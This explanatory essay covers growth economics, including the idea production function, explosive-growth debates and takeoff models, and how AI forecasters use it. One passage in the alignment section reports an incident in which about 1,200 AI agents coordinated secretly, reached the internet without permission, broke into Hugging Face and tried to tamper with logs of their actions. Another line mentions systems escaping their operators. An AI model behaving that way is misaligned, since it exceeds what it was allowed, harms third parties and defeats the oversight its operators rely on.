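# Growth Economics in AI Safety: Its Influence on Takeoff Forecasts and Priorities, and Its Absence from Alignment Methods

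## Growth theory and the AI safety terms needed to follow it

Growth economics studies why living standards rise over decades and centuries, and what determines how fast they rise. Since 1990, much of the field has centred on one equation that relates technological progress to the amount of research people do. AI safety studies how advanced AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it.

Within AI safety, people who forecast AI progress routinely use the equation. In September 2026, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) started their analysis of self-improving AI in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* with a 1995 growth model, replacing technology with AI algorithms. The same month, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a group with members at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and several universities, asked in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* whether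 automated research effort could outgrow diminishing returns, the central comparison in the 1995 model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) added another growth model of AI research in October. Researchers who try to make AI systems behave as intended seem to use these equations far less, though they study the same systems and often work for the same companies. Judging whether this difference is odd, and why, requires some terms from both growth theory and AI safety.

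### The idea production function

Economists write A for the level of technology. They usually measure a whole economy's A by total factor productivity (TFP), the output a country gets from a given amount of labor and capital. A can also stand for one technology, such as the density of computer chips or the yield of corn. Cunningham and colleagues use A for algorithmic efficiency in AI, which is higher when it takes less computing power to train a model to a given level. One measure of this efficiency, based on the computation needed to match OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

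The idea production function gives the growth rate of A. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, writes it like this:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

R is research effort, for instance the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. With λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. With λ = 0.5, it multiplies the rate by only about 1.4. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 0, they don't get harder. With β = 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given number of researchers can produce, and with β = 3 it cuts that rate to an eighth.

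An "idea" here means a proportional improvement, so going from 100 to 101 counts the same as going from 1,000 to 1,010. This makes β easy to misread. When β is between 0 and 1, each researcher adds more to A in absolute terms than earlier researchers did, but raises it by a smaller percentage.

The total number of researchers matters, rather than the number per person, because ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much for everyone else. Jones compares computers with software. Equipping a million workers takes a million computers, but someone has to write the code for a spreadsheet only once. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas.

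### Romer, Jones and the steady growth rate

In *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), Romer in effect set λ = 1 and β = 0, which makes growth proportional to the number of researchers. A constant research workforce then sustains exponential growth forever, and a subsidy that doubles the workforce permanently doubles the growth rate. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, point out that Romer considered whether research opportunities might diminish, but saw no evidence of this in recent history.

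Five years later, Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, pointed to evidence that rich countries had greatly expanded their research workforces without a matching rise in growth rates. His remedy was to let β be greater than zero, which produces what economists call semi-endogenous growth. Research inside the model still produces the growth, but the long-run rate depends on factors set outside the model, above all population growth.

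The steady rate takes two lines to derive. If A grows at a constant rate, the right-hand side of the equation must be constant too. Call the growth rate of research effort n. Then R^λ rises at λn a year, while A^(−β) falls at β times the growth rate of A. The two cancel only when

growth rate of A = λn/β

Suppose λ = 1 and β = 3.1, roughly in line with the λ/β of about 0.32 that *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives for the US economy. If research effort grows 4% a year, technology (A) grows 4/3.1, or about 1.3%, a year. A then doubles in about 54 years, by which time the country needs more than eight times as many researchers to maintain 1.3% growth.

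If the number of researchers stays constant, growth in Romer's model continues at 1.3%. With β = 3.1, it falls to half that rate after about 25 years and to a quarter after about 75. Growth never quite stops, but it is no longer exponential. The models also differ on what happens if the research workforce doubles once. In Romer's 1990 model, the doubling permanently raises the growth rate. With β = 3.1 and the workforce growing at 4% after the doubling, the growth rate of A doubles at first and then falls back to 1.3%, leaving technology about 25% higher than it would otherwise have been.

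The "long run" can be very long, though. Jones calculates how many years an economy growing at 2% takes to get halfway back to a steady rate of 1%. It takes 14 years if β = 3 and 203 years if β = 0.2. A field with a small β can therefore grow faster than its steady rate for many decades, so λn/β alone is a poor guide to the next decade. US history shows the same thing. Income per person has grown by roughly 2% a year since 1950, but population growth accounts for only about 0.3 percentage points of that in Jones's rough accounting. Most of the rest came from rising schooling, a growing share of people doing research and better use of talent, none of which can continue forever.

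### Measuring how fast ideas get harder to find

The standard measurement of β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, and check whether it stays constant over time, as it should if β is zero.

In the working paper that preceded the article, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) used TFP growth in each decade as the output. The input was based on US investment in intellectual property, which is mostly research and development but includes software, books and films. They divided this investment by the earnings of college-educated men to get the number of skilled people the money could have hired. Since the 1930s this measure of research effort had risen 23-fold, while research productivity had fallen 41-fold. The rise in effort accounts for most of the fall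 in productivity, since growth slowed by less than a factor of two. Research productivity halved about every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort that often to keep its growth rate constant.

Some economists had already objected to economy-wide figures of this kind because research on each product may be as productive as ever, with researchers spread over more products. Bloom and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise for individual technologies and firms. The table below shows some of their estimates. The last column is calculated from β, assuming λ = 1.

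| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β | Effort needed to keep the same growth rate after A doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 | about 11 times |
| Chip density (Moore's law) | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | about 1.15 times |
| Corn yields, two measures of research | 1969–2009 | −9.9% and −6.2% | 7.2 and 4.5 | about 147 and 23 times |
| Cotton yields, two measures of research | 1969–2009 | −3.4% and +1.3% | 2.5 and −0.9 | about 5.7 and 0.5 times |
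| Listed firms, by sales | three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 | about 2.1 times |

β is above zero for everything in the table except one of the cotton measures, but its size varies enormously. Chips have the smallest positive β, even though their research productivity fell faster than that of the economy as a whole. Doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers by the end of the period as in the early 1970s. Density grew about 35% a year while research productivity fell about 7%, which gives a β of 7/35, or 0.2. Each doubling made the next one only about 15% harder, but there were about 21 doublings, and 1.15 multiplied by itself 21 times is close to 18. Anyone who wants to forecast AI has to decide whether AI software is more like chips or more like corn, and they can't determine that from the theory. They need data on AI to estimate the ratio λ/β for software, which forecasters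 call r.

The 1.3% in the worked example does not test the model, because economists estimated β from much the same growth and research figures. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) also points out that the value of 0.32 for λ/β depends on assuming that the equation holds with λ well above zero, which the data of Bloom and colleagues do not establish. If λ were close to zero, extra researchers would add almost nothing, so growth per researcher would fall whenever the workforce expanded, even if ideas were as easy to find as ever. Without some independent reason to believe that λ is sizeable, even the claim that β is well above zero is open to doubt.

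Fort and colleagues raise a different objection. They matched US firms to their patents from 1977 onward and found the familiar aggregate pattern, in which research spending rose threefold while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. But patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar increased. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 1% more on research tended to get 0.26% more patents; by the mid-2010s, it tended to get 0.48% more. The part of firms' growth that patents don't account for weakened. This suggests that some of the slowdown may come from regulation, market structure or the slower spread of other firms' inventions, rather than from a decline in research productivity. The evidence isn't conclusive because, as Fort and colleagues concede, patents capture only some ideas.

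Bloom and colleagues partly anticipated this, remarking that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. The gap between research effort and growth looks solid, but its cause is disputed, which matters for anyone applying the estimated β elsewhere. If the β of the US economy also reflects decades of regulation and changing markets, there is little reason to expect the same value inside an AI company.

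### When population and technology sped each other up

If β is above zero and research effort grows at a constant percentage rate n, the growth rate of technology settles at λn/β. But growth can keep accelerating if better technology increases the number of researchers. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, argued that this happened for most of human history.

The argument combines two assumptions. The first is that a larger population makes technology advance faster, because more people have more ideas and, since ideas are nonrival, everyone can use them. The second is that before modern times technology limited how many people the land could feed, so better technology soon led to a larger population. Together, these imply that the growth rate of population is proportional to its size. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, whereas in exponential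 growth every doubling takes the same time. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500, then 250, and the entire endless series fits into 2,000 years, so the pattern must break down before then.

Kremer tested the idea on world population since one million B.C. and found support for it. As a second check, he compared societies that had no contact with one another and found that those that started with more people later had faster technological change and population growth.

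The loop can continue even if ideas get harder to find. If population, and with it research effort, rises in proportion to A^k, then the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λk − β), and growth accelerates as long as λk is larger than β. For this reason, Erdil and Besiroglu treat the long historical acceleration as evidence for semi-endogenous theory, though they grant that people reasonably dispute both the quality of the ancient data and how well such models fit them. The acceleration ended around 1900, when greater wealth stopped leading to larger families. Automation might restart it, since people can use extra output to build machines. Trammell and Korinek examine this possibility at length in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023).

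### Timelines, takeoff, existential risk and alignment

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach given levels of ability. For example, Chan and colleagues mention some tentative extrapolations in which, by mid-2028, AI systems complete AI research projects that now take months.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and forecasters try to predict how fast this will happen. Two forecasters can agree that human-level AI will arrive in 2030 but disagree about takeoff, if one expects it to last twenty years and the other expects six months. Those who expect a fast takeoff usually assume that AI systems will do the AI research. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" for an acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less, and call it software-driven when it doesn't require better chips or more of them.

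Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent catastrophe. A war that killed a tenth of humanity would not count if civilization recovered. Economists who model the risk often express it as a hazard rate, written δ, which is the probability per year that the catastrophe happens. For AI, the usual worry is loss of control. Chan and colleagues describe highly capable systems that escape their operators and act against human interests, with extinction as the extreme outcome.

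Technical alignment research tries to train, test and understand AI systems so that they pursue the goals their developers intend. Failures of the kind it tries to prevent have already happened. Chan and colleagues describe how roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, each supposed to work alone on a cybersecurity test, coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

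Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a well-known alignment method. It starts with a language model that can already write fluent text but has no particular tendency to be helpful or honest. The model produces two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer people will choose. In the usual formula, if one answer scores a point higher than another, people should prefer it about 73% of the time. Finally, developers train the original model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

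The method rewards what people approve of, and people can approve of a wrong answer, especially when the task is too hard for them to check. Much alignment research addresses this problem by studying how to supervise a system more capable than its supervisor, or how to tell from a model's internal workings whether its output is honest. Day to day, researchers ask which comparisons to collect, how well the reward model matches human judgment, and what the trained system does in situations nobody tested. They can work on all of these questions without a value for β. Deciding how many people should work on them, and how soon, is a separate activity called prioritization.

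## When automation makes economic growth explosive

In Kremer's loop, better technology led to more people, and more people produced more ideas. The loop broke when richer families stopped having more children. Today, higher output leads to more machines but not more people. As long as machines only help people work, the number of people still limits growth. If machines can replace workers and researchers, higher output effectively adds more of both, and growth can start to accelerate again.

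Economists call growth explosive when its rate keeps rising. Forecasters often use the word for world economic growth above 30% a year, about ten times today's rate. At 30%, output doubles roughly every 2.6 years.

### From more people to more machines

Machines that need people to run them have diminishing returns. Capital earns about a third of income, which implies that doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only about a quarter. But if machines can do every job, including building more machines, doubling them doubles output.

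Suppose a dollar's worth of machines produces 33 cents of output a year, the economy reinvests a quarter of its output, and 5% of the machines wear out each year. Output and the stock of machines then both grow by about 3.3% a year. If better technology doubles what each machine produces, growth rises to 11.5%. If it doubles again, growth reaches 28%. The growth rate therefore keeps climbing as long as technology keeps improving, even if people still do all the research. In their review of such models, Trammell and Korinek find it a robust result that fully automating production would, by itself, dramatically raise growth.

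Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, worked out what happens when machines do only part of the work. Take the idea production function and let machines do a share f of research tasks, while the number of human researchers stays fixed. If the stock of machines rises by 1%, the level of technology eventually rises by f/β percent (with λ = 1). Better technology raises output, and some of the extra output buys yet more machines. Economists write α for capital's share of income. Counting those extra machines, a 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1/(1−α) percent, or 1.5% if α is a third. The full circuit from machines to ideas to output and back to machines therefore multiplies the original 1% by

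f / ((1−α)β)

If this value is above 1, each trip around the loop adds more than the last, and growth explodes. With α at a third and the economy-wide β of 3.1, fully automating research gives only 0.48, so each trip adds about half as much as the last and the effect fades. Automating research alone would make growth explosive only if β were below 1.5.

The same chapter covers bottlenecks, drawing on the economist William Baumol's observation that spending shifts toward whatever resists productivity growth. In the extreme case every task is essential, so the work that still needs people limits output. If a product takes ten hours of human work and machines take over five of them for free, the same workforce can make at most twice as many, however fast the machines become. If machines take over nine hours, output can rise tenfold.

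But that limit moves if automation continues. For output to grow 30% a year in this example, the human hours needed to make each product must fall by about 23% a year. Much of the later argument over explosive growth is about whether a decline even close to that fast is realistic.

### Could it happen this century?

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker deciding how much to spend on risks from advanced AI, investigated explosive growth because of its own forecasts. Its researcher Ajeya Cotra had estimated a probability of about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100 for AI that raises world growth to 20–30% a year. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) examined whether economics gave strong reasons to dismiss these forecasts.

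Income per person in the richest countries has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years without speeding up. Over the past 10,000 years, however, growth in world output has accelerated. It took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, then only a few hundred to reach 3%. A simple curve that fits these data well reaches infinite output by 2047. Davidson doesn't treat that date as a forecast, but argues that Kremer's loop and its breakdown explain both trends, and that AI systems that substitute well for people would restore the loop. Davidson adds that, even for someone who distrusts the models, 120 years of steady growth is too short a record to rule out another acceleration.

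In the survey Davidson relied on, economists who had made long-run forecasts expected much slower growth. Every one of them thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average up to 2100, and the mean forecast was 2.1%. Davidson gives this limited weight because the survey didn't mention AI or ask about extreme outcomes, and few of the experts specialized in such forecasts. Davidson concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain". Stagnation is also plausible, because slower population growth means fewer new researchers.

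An increase in annual growth from 3% to 30% looks less natural in percentage points than as a ratio. Global growth has risen by about three points over centuries, and has never risen by anything close to 27. After 25 years of 30% growth, the world economy would be about 700 times larger. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in Asterisk with the economist Matt Clancy, Tamay Besiroglu replied that accelerations of roughly this order are "something of a historical norm", and that poor countries catching up with rich ones have often grown at double-digit rates. The second precedent is weaker than it seems, because countries that are catching up can copy existing technology.

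Erdil and Besiroglu made the theoretical case more directly in their 2023 review for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. If AI can do people's work, an economy can double its machines and its AI workers together, which doubles output even without new inventions. Better technology then raises output further. So even a β of 3.1, which means steeply diminishing returns to research, would slow the acceleration without preventing it. They considered nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of aligning AI, and judged most unlikely to be decisive. They called explosive growth plausible but said that high confidence in it was unwarranted.

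The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* describes both Davidson's report and this review as useful thought experiments with limited methods. That seems fair. Both make a good case that AI that can replace nearly all human labor would cause explosive growth, but they have much less evidence about how soon such AI will exist and how quickly businesses would adopt it.

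Epoch AI later tried to model growth on the way to full automation as well as the end point. *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth in its GATE model could exceed 20% a year when AI had automated only 30% of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30% required automating 50–70% of them. Epoch's researchers had expected fast growth, but not so early. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025), a compendium of published estimates, reports that the model also puts optimal investment in AI for 2025 at about $25 trillion. This is not far below annual US GDP, which suggests that GATE leaves out something important about how investors behave or what they know. Erdil, GATE's lead author, does not himself expect US growth to average 30% over the next decade.

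### The 2026 condition for explosive growth

Earlier models mostly had one kind of technology and one β. But chip density has a β of about 0.2 and the US economy one above 3, so it matters a great deal which research AI automates. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, give each kind of research its own β and let progress in one speed up the others. Growth in their model is explosive when

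fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1−α)βA) > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI does in one part of the economy. The table explains each term and shows how much it adds to the sum if AI does every task in that part. These amounts assume βS = 1, βH = 0.2, βA = 3.1 and, as before, α = 1/3.

| Term | What it stands for | Adds at full automation |
|---|---|---|
| fY | fY: share of tasks automated in producing goods and services | 1 |
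| fS/βS | fS: share automated in software research; βS: how fast AI software gets harder to improve | 1 |
| fH/βH | fH: share automated in hardware research; βH: how fast computer chips get harder to improve | 5 |
| fA/((1−α)βA) | fA: share automated in all other research; βA: how fast technology in general gets harder to improve; α: capital's share of income | 0.48 |

The condition comes from tracing the effects of a 1% increase in the amount of work AI can do. That amount depends on how much money goes into chips, how good the chips are and how efficiently the software uses them. With 1% more AI work, software eventually improves by fS/βS percent and chips by fH/βH percent. Output rises by fY percent through production, once the stock of ordinary machines has adjusted, and by a further fA/((1−α)βA) percent through general technology. This last term is the 2019 formula. Higher output pays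 for more chips, so software, hardware and spending together increase the amount of AI work by the sum of the four terms. If the sum is above 1, the original 1% increase leads to a further increase of more than 1%, and growth accelerates.

Two of these loops are technological, since better software and better chips make AI research more productive. The others are financial, since higher output funds more research. No single loop has to be strong enough to make growth explosive on its own.

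The thresholds are surprisingly low. If AI automates the same share of tasks everywhere, the sum is about 7.5 times that share, so it passes 1 when the share reaches 13%. If AI automates only software and hardware research, the sum is 6 times the share, and the threshold is 17%.

Hardware contributes 5 of the 7.5 because βH is so small. If βH were 1 instead of 0.2, the threshold for automation everywhere would rise from 13% to 29%. If AI could not help with hardware research at all, the threshold would be about 40%. The 13% figure therefore depends on chips continuing to improve as they did under Moore's law. The low βH comes from a period in which engineers kept shrinking the same basic device, and it may not last.

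At exactly 1 the loop sustains steady growth, and slightly above 1 growth can accelerate very slowly, so crossing the threshold need not make growth jump. The condition determines whether growth eventually explodes, but Davidson and colleagues need a simulation to estimate when.

The simulation starts from recent trends in AI progress and assumes that AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in the other sectors. Within six years, the model reaches a singularity, the point at which growth becomes infinite. In the formula, software contributes 1, hardware 0.25, production 0.05 and general research about 0.02, for a total of 1.32.

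The 5% assumption is modest, but assuming full automation of software research is not. The result is also sensitive to βS, since the sum falls below 1 if βS is above about 1.5 and the other terms are unchanged. A feedback loop in software alone, the case that takeoff forecasters study most, needs a βS below 1. In the simulation, a little automation elsewhere makes up for borderline software returns. AI forecasters had tended to ask whether software could explode by itself, and the most important thing the model adds for them is probably that it may not have to.

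### Weak links

In the simple form of the condition, each 1% increase in AI work raises research input by a fixed percentage, however much AI work there already is. People who emphasize bottlenecks doubt this because they expect the remaining human tasks to matter more and more, as in the ten-hour product.

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti make the most developed version of this case. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* starts with the history of automation, dividing production in key US sectors into tasks and estimating how fast machines and people have each improved at them. Machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. Over 24 years, a three-point lead makes a task about twice as productive as it would have been if people had kept doing it. Jones and Tonetti argue that most of the benefit of automation comes from moving tasks from people,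 who improve slowly, to machines that improve quickly.

Then they build a model in which automation spreads through both production and research. Growth does accelerate, but "remarkably slowly". *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites their findings that AI makes output 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Growth accelerates slowly in the model because tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so output is held back by "weak links", the essential tasks that nobody has managed to speed up. The standard illustration is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was destroyed in 1986 because a rubber seal failed in the cold, even though thousands of far more sophisticated parts worked.

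Computing is the best historical evidence for this view. Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), notes that a desk computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. US growth stayed near 2% throughout that period. One reason, Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, is that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. Large gains come only after automation has removed the vast majority of these weak links.

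This is strong evidence that enormous progress in one input need not speed up the economy, but weaker evidence about a technology that could improve nearly all inputs at once. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes this point against Jones and Tonetti, who assume a fixed set of tasks and extend a century-long trend in which the share not yet automated shrinks at a steady percentage rate. That trend comes from machines that each did a few particular things. If AI is general enough to learn the remaining tasks, they could be automated much faster. Jones and Tonetti's own model also gives very different results when its inputs change. In their fastest scenario, which extends something like Moore's law to everything AI does, growth reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then.

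Davidson and colleagues likewise find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. The ten-hour product shows how this can happen. The remaining human hours cap output at any moment, but if those hours shrink by 23% a year, the cap rises by 30% a year. Both sides therefore accept that weak links exist and that removing them quickly would produce explosive growth. They disagree about how quickly this will happen, which theory can't determine. The historical trend supports Jones and Tonetti, but AI optimists expect a decisive break from that trend.

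Slow growth would not mean low risk, however. Jones points out that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while speeding up the dangers, because damage to a single link can break the whole chain. A system that is superhuman at programming but little help elsewhere might barely raise GDP but still let someone attack the financial system.

### Double-digit growth within fifteen years

Few economists deny that explosive growth is possible in principle. The liveliest dispute in 2026 was over whether it would happen in the next decade or so. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) collect some of the predictions they dispute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested growth of 10–15% a year, and the investor and former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has suggested 30% or more. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas has suggested that the economy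 will double repeatedly during the 2030s.

Moll and Imas think an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, and they show that in a slightly modified textbook model, such an explosion can make economic growth explosive. But they consider growth above 10% in the next 10–15 years extremely unlikely, and offer 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline.

They recommend thinking about levels before growth rates, because double-digit growth then sounds much less like a modest improvement on the present. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows at 4.7% a year, more than twice the current rate of about 2%. At 16.6% a year, it would be ten times larger after 15 years and a hundred times larger after 30. For the ten-hour product, doubling in 15 years requires machines to replace half of the human work in that time, and tenfold growth requires them to replace 90%.

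According to Moll and Imas, explosive growth would require five things at once: fast automation throughout the economy, continued heavy spending on whatever AI automates, enough buyers and investors, no AI-driven cyberattacks that destroy a lot of value, and explosive technological progress from automated research.

The second and third of these concern demand, which the simpler growth models mostly ignore. People who can buy software and manufactured goods for almost nothing may spend their money on other things. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects spending to move toward a "relational sector" of goods and services whose value depends on who provides them, which might include live performances or lessons from a trusted teacher. If so, the part of the economy with explosive productivity would keep shrinking as a share of GDP. *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul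 2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, describes another way demand could run short. Large-scale automation raises the share of output that goes into investment, which leaves a smaller consumer market, and AI innovators ultimately need that market to earn a return.

The list of five is stricter than growth theory requires. In the model of Davidson and colleagues, AI does only 5% of the tasks outside software, so the explosion starts before automation spreads across the economy. Full automation of production could also raise growth a great deal without automated research. The list is more persuasive over 10 to 15 years, because even an economy with very capable AI has to build things. Economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on AI and growth said that power plants, data centers and robotic factories take many years to build, and that businesses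 take time to adopt new tools. GDP may also miss part of AI's benefit, so a disappointing growth rate would not prove that AI had changed little.

### How far apart the forecasts are

Cunningham's compendium lists 14 estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, 12 of them below 3 percentage points. The lowest, 0.07 points, comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. He estimates that about 20% of US work tasks are exposed to AI and that companies could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Automating a task saves about 27% of its labor cost. After an adjustment for labor's share of total costs, productivity ends up at most 0.71% higher after a decade.

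This calculation assumes that AI cuts the cost of some existing tasks once and that research continues as before. That is a defensible way to estimate the effect of a modest technology, but it can't predict explosive growth because it leaves out the feedback that would cause it. The estimate also depends on the inputs. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's paper with one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who put different values into the same formula and got a median estimate of 0.68 percentage points a year, almost ten times Acemoglu's.

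The highest forecasts in the compendium are GATE's, at 30 points, and a scenario by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, at 18. Korinek and Suh assume that AI can do all human work within 20 years, and derive growth of about 18% a year and a fall in wages of roughly 85%. Because their result depends on that assumption, it is misleading to compare it directly with Acemoglu's. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the gap between the highest and lowest forecasts at close to a quadrillion dollars by 2035, but some of that gap exists because the forecasts estimate different things.

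Some economists have written about both explosive growth and slower effects, so the disagreement is not simply between economists and AI developers. Aghion and Jones wrote the 2019 analysis of how automation could produce a singularity, but both now forecast or model slow effects. Korinek co-wrote the 2026 paper with the six-year singularity, then worked with Jones on *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), in which growth reaches double digits only in the extreme case.

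*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) compares growth forecasts from academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected annual growth of 2.5%. The executives and researchers who publicly predict growth of 15% or 30% may therefore not be typical even of their own companies.

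To test whether disagreement about AI progress explains the cautious forecasts, the survey also had respondents suppose that AI would advance extremely fast by 2030, surpassing people at many cognitive and physical tasks. Their growth forecast for 2050 was still only 3.5% a year, according to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). So the cautious forecasters doubt that even very capable AI would produce fast growth, the same doubt that separates Jones and Tonetti from Davidson and colleagues.

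Moll has bet the philosopher Will MacAskill and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that US output per person will not rise by 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession would not be enough. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that Moll will pay $80,000 if growth reaches 15% and receive $20,000 if it doesn't. At those odds, the bet makes sense for MacAskill and Patel if they put the chance above 20%, and for Moll if he puts it below, so their estimates could be fairly close, such as 25% and 15%.

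## How forecasters turned a growth equation into a takeoff model

Double-digit GDP growth requires factories, power plants and customers as well as capable AI. Forecasters who study takeoff often leave most of that out and ask how quickly AI would improve once AI systems did the AI research. Many assume that the number of computer chips stays fixed. Companies can change software in days, so this feedback loop could run much faster than one that depends on construction.

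To model it, they took the idea production function and changed what its letters stand for.

### Replacing researchers with software

In the idea production function, the growth rate of technology is R^λ × A^(−β). To apply it to AI, forecasters replace A with S, the efficiency of AI software. S doubles when the same chips can do twice as much AI work, for instance by running twice as many copies of an equally capable system.

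R is still research effort. While people do the research, better software doesn't create more researchers. But if AI systems can do all of it, research effort depends on how many of them the chips can run, and that number is proportional to S. Putting S in place of R gives

growth rate of S = constant × S^λ × S^(−β) = constant × S^(λ−β)

The constant reflects the fixed stock of chips. Better software now has two opposite effects. It adds AI researchers, which raises the growth rate by a factor of S^λ, and it uses up the easier improvements, which lowers it by a factor of S^β. Progress accelerates when λ is larger than β, or equivalently when r = λ/β is above 1. Kremer's population model works the same way, with extra people in place of extra AI systems.

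The ratio r is also the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles, so forecasters can estimate r before AI does any research. When progress is steady, software efficiency grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort, so r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort. If research effort doubled and software efficiency tripled every year, r would be about 1.6.

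The table works through two cases, both with λ = 0.6.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Growth rate varies as | S^0.1 | S^(−0.15) |
| Effect on the growth rate each time S doubles | up 7% | down 10% |
| Growth rate after ten doublings, compared with the start | 2 times | 0.35 times |
| Time for ten doublings, if the first takes a month | 7.5 months | 17 months |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. With r = 1.2, each doubling takes slightly less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings fit into 15 months, so something outside the equation has to stop the growth. With r = 0.8, progress keeps slowing, but software efficiency still doubles ten times, an increase of about 1,000-fold, in under a year and a half. The starting speed can therefore matter as much as whether r is above or below 1.

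How sharply progress accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β, not on r alone. If λ were 1 and r still 1.2, each doubling would raise the growth rate by 12% instead of 7%.

### Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

Davidson built an early and much more elaborate version for Open Philanthropy in 2023. It models the whole economy and includes the period when AI has automated only part of research. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out its three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines ordinary capital, human labor and effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency.

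In Davidson's model, the number of tasks AI can do depends on the largest training run so far. Davidson drew here on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" framework, which estimates how much computation it would take to train AI that can do people's work, partly by comparison with the brain. As training runs grow, AI takes over a larger share of tasks, as in the 2019 model by Aghion, Jones and Jones, and workers move immediately to the remaining tasks. Output then pays for more chips and research, research improves both chips and software, and the model repeats the calculation for the next period.

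Davidson measures takeoff from the point when AI could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy to the point when it could do all of them. Suppose training AI that can do all the tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that can do 20% of them. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, takeoff takes four years. Takeoff is shorter if AI speeds up research as it does more of the tasks.

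Davidson ran the model many times with different plausible inputs. The median date for AI that could do all cognitive work was 2045, and the median takeoff lasted 3.6 years, counting only runs in which such AI arrived before 2100.

When a reader asked how much depended on the growth theory, Davidson answered that semi-endogenous models were "very important" to the forecast and added, "I don't know of a better approach." Past trends in chips and software reflect how fast research effort was growing at the time, and Davidson expected AI and extra investment to make it grow much faster. A semi-endogenous model reproduces those trends if effort keeps growing as before, and predicts faster progress if effort grows faster. That is a good reason to prefer the model to simply extending the trends, though it doesn't guarantee that the historical relation between effort and progress will hold.

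Other parts of the model rest on judgment. Davidson made bottlenecks much tighter for goods and services than for research, reasoning that billions of copies of the best human minds could speed up research a lot but couldn't increase the output of goods nearly as much with the technology available at the time. The model has no separate constraint for training data. It also assumes that investment jumps once enough companies and governments "wake up" to AI's potential, without calculating whether the investment would be profitable.

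### Forethought's estimates of a software explosion

Two years later, researchers at Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, dropped most of the economy from the model. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Davidson, holds the stock of chips constant and examines whether software progress alone could accelerate.

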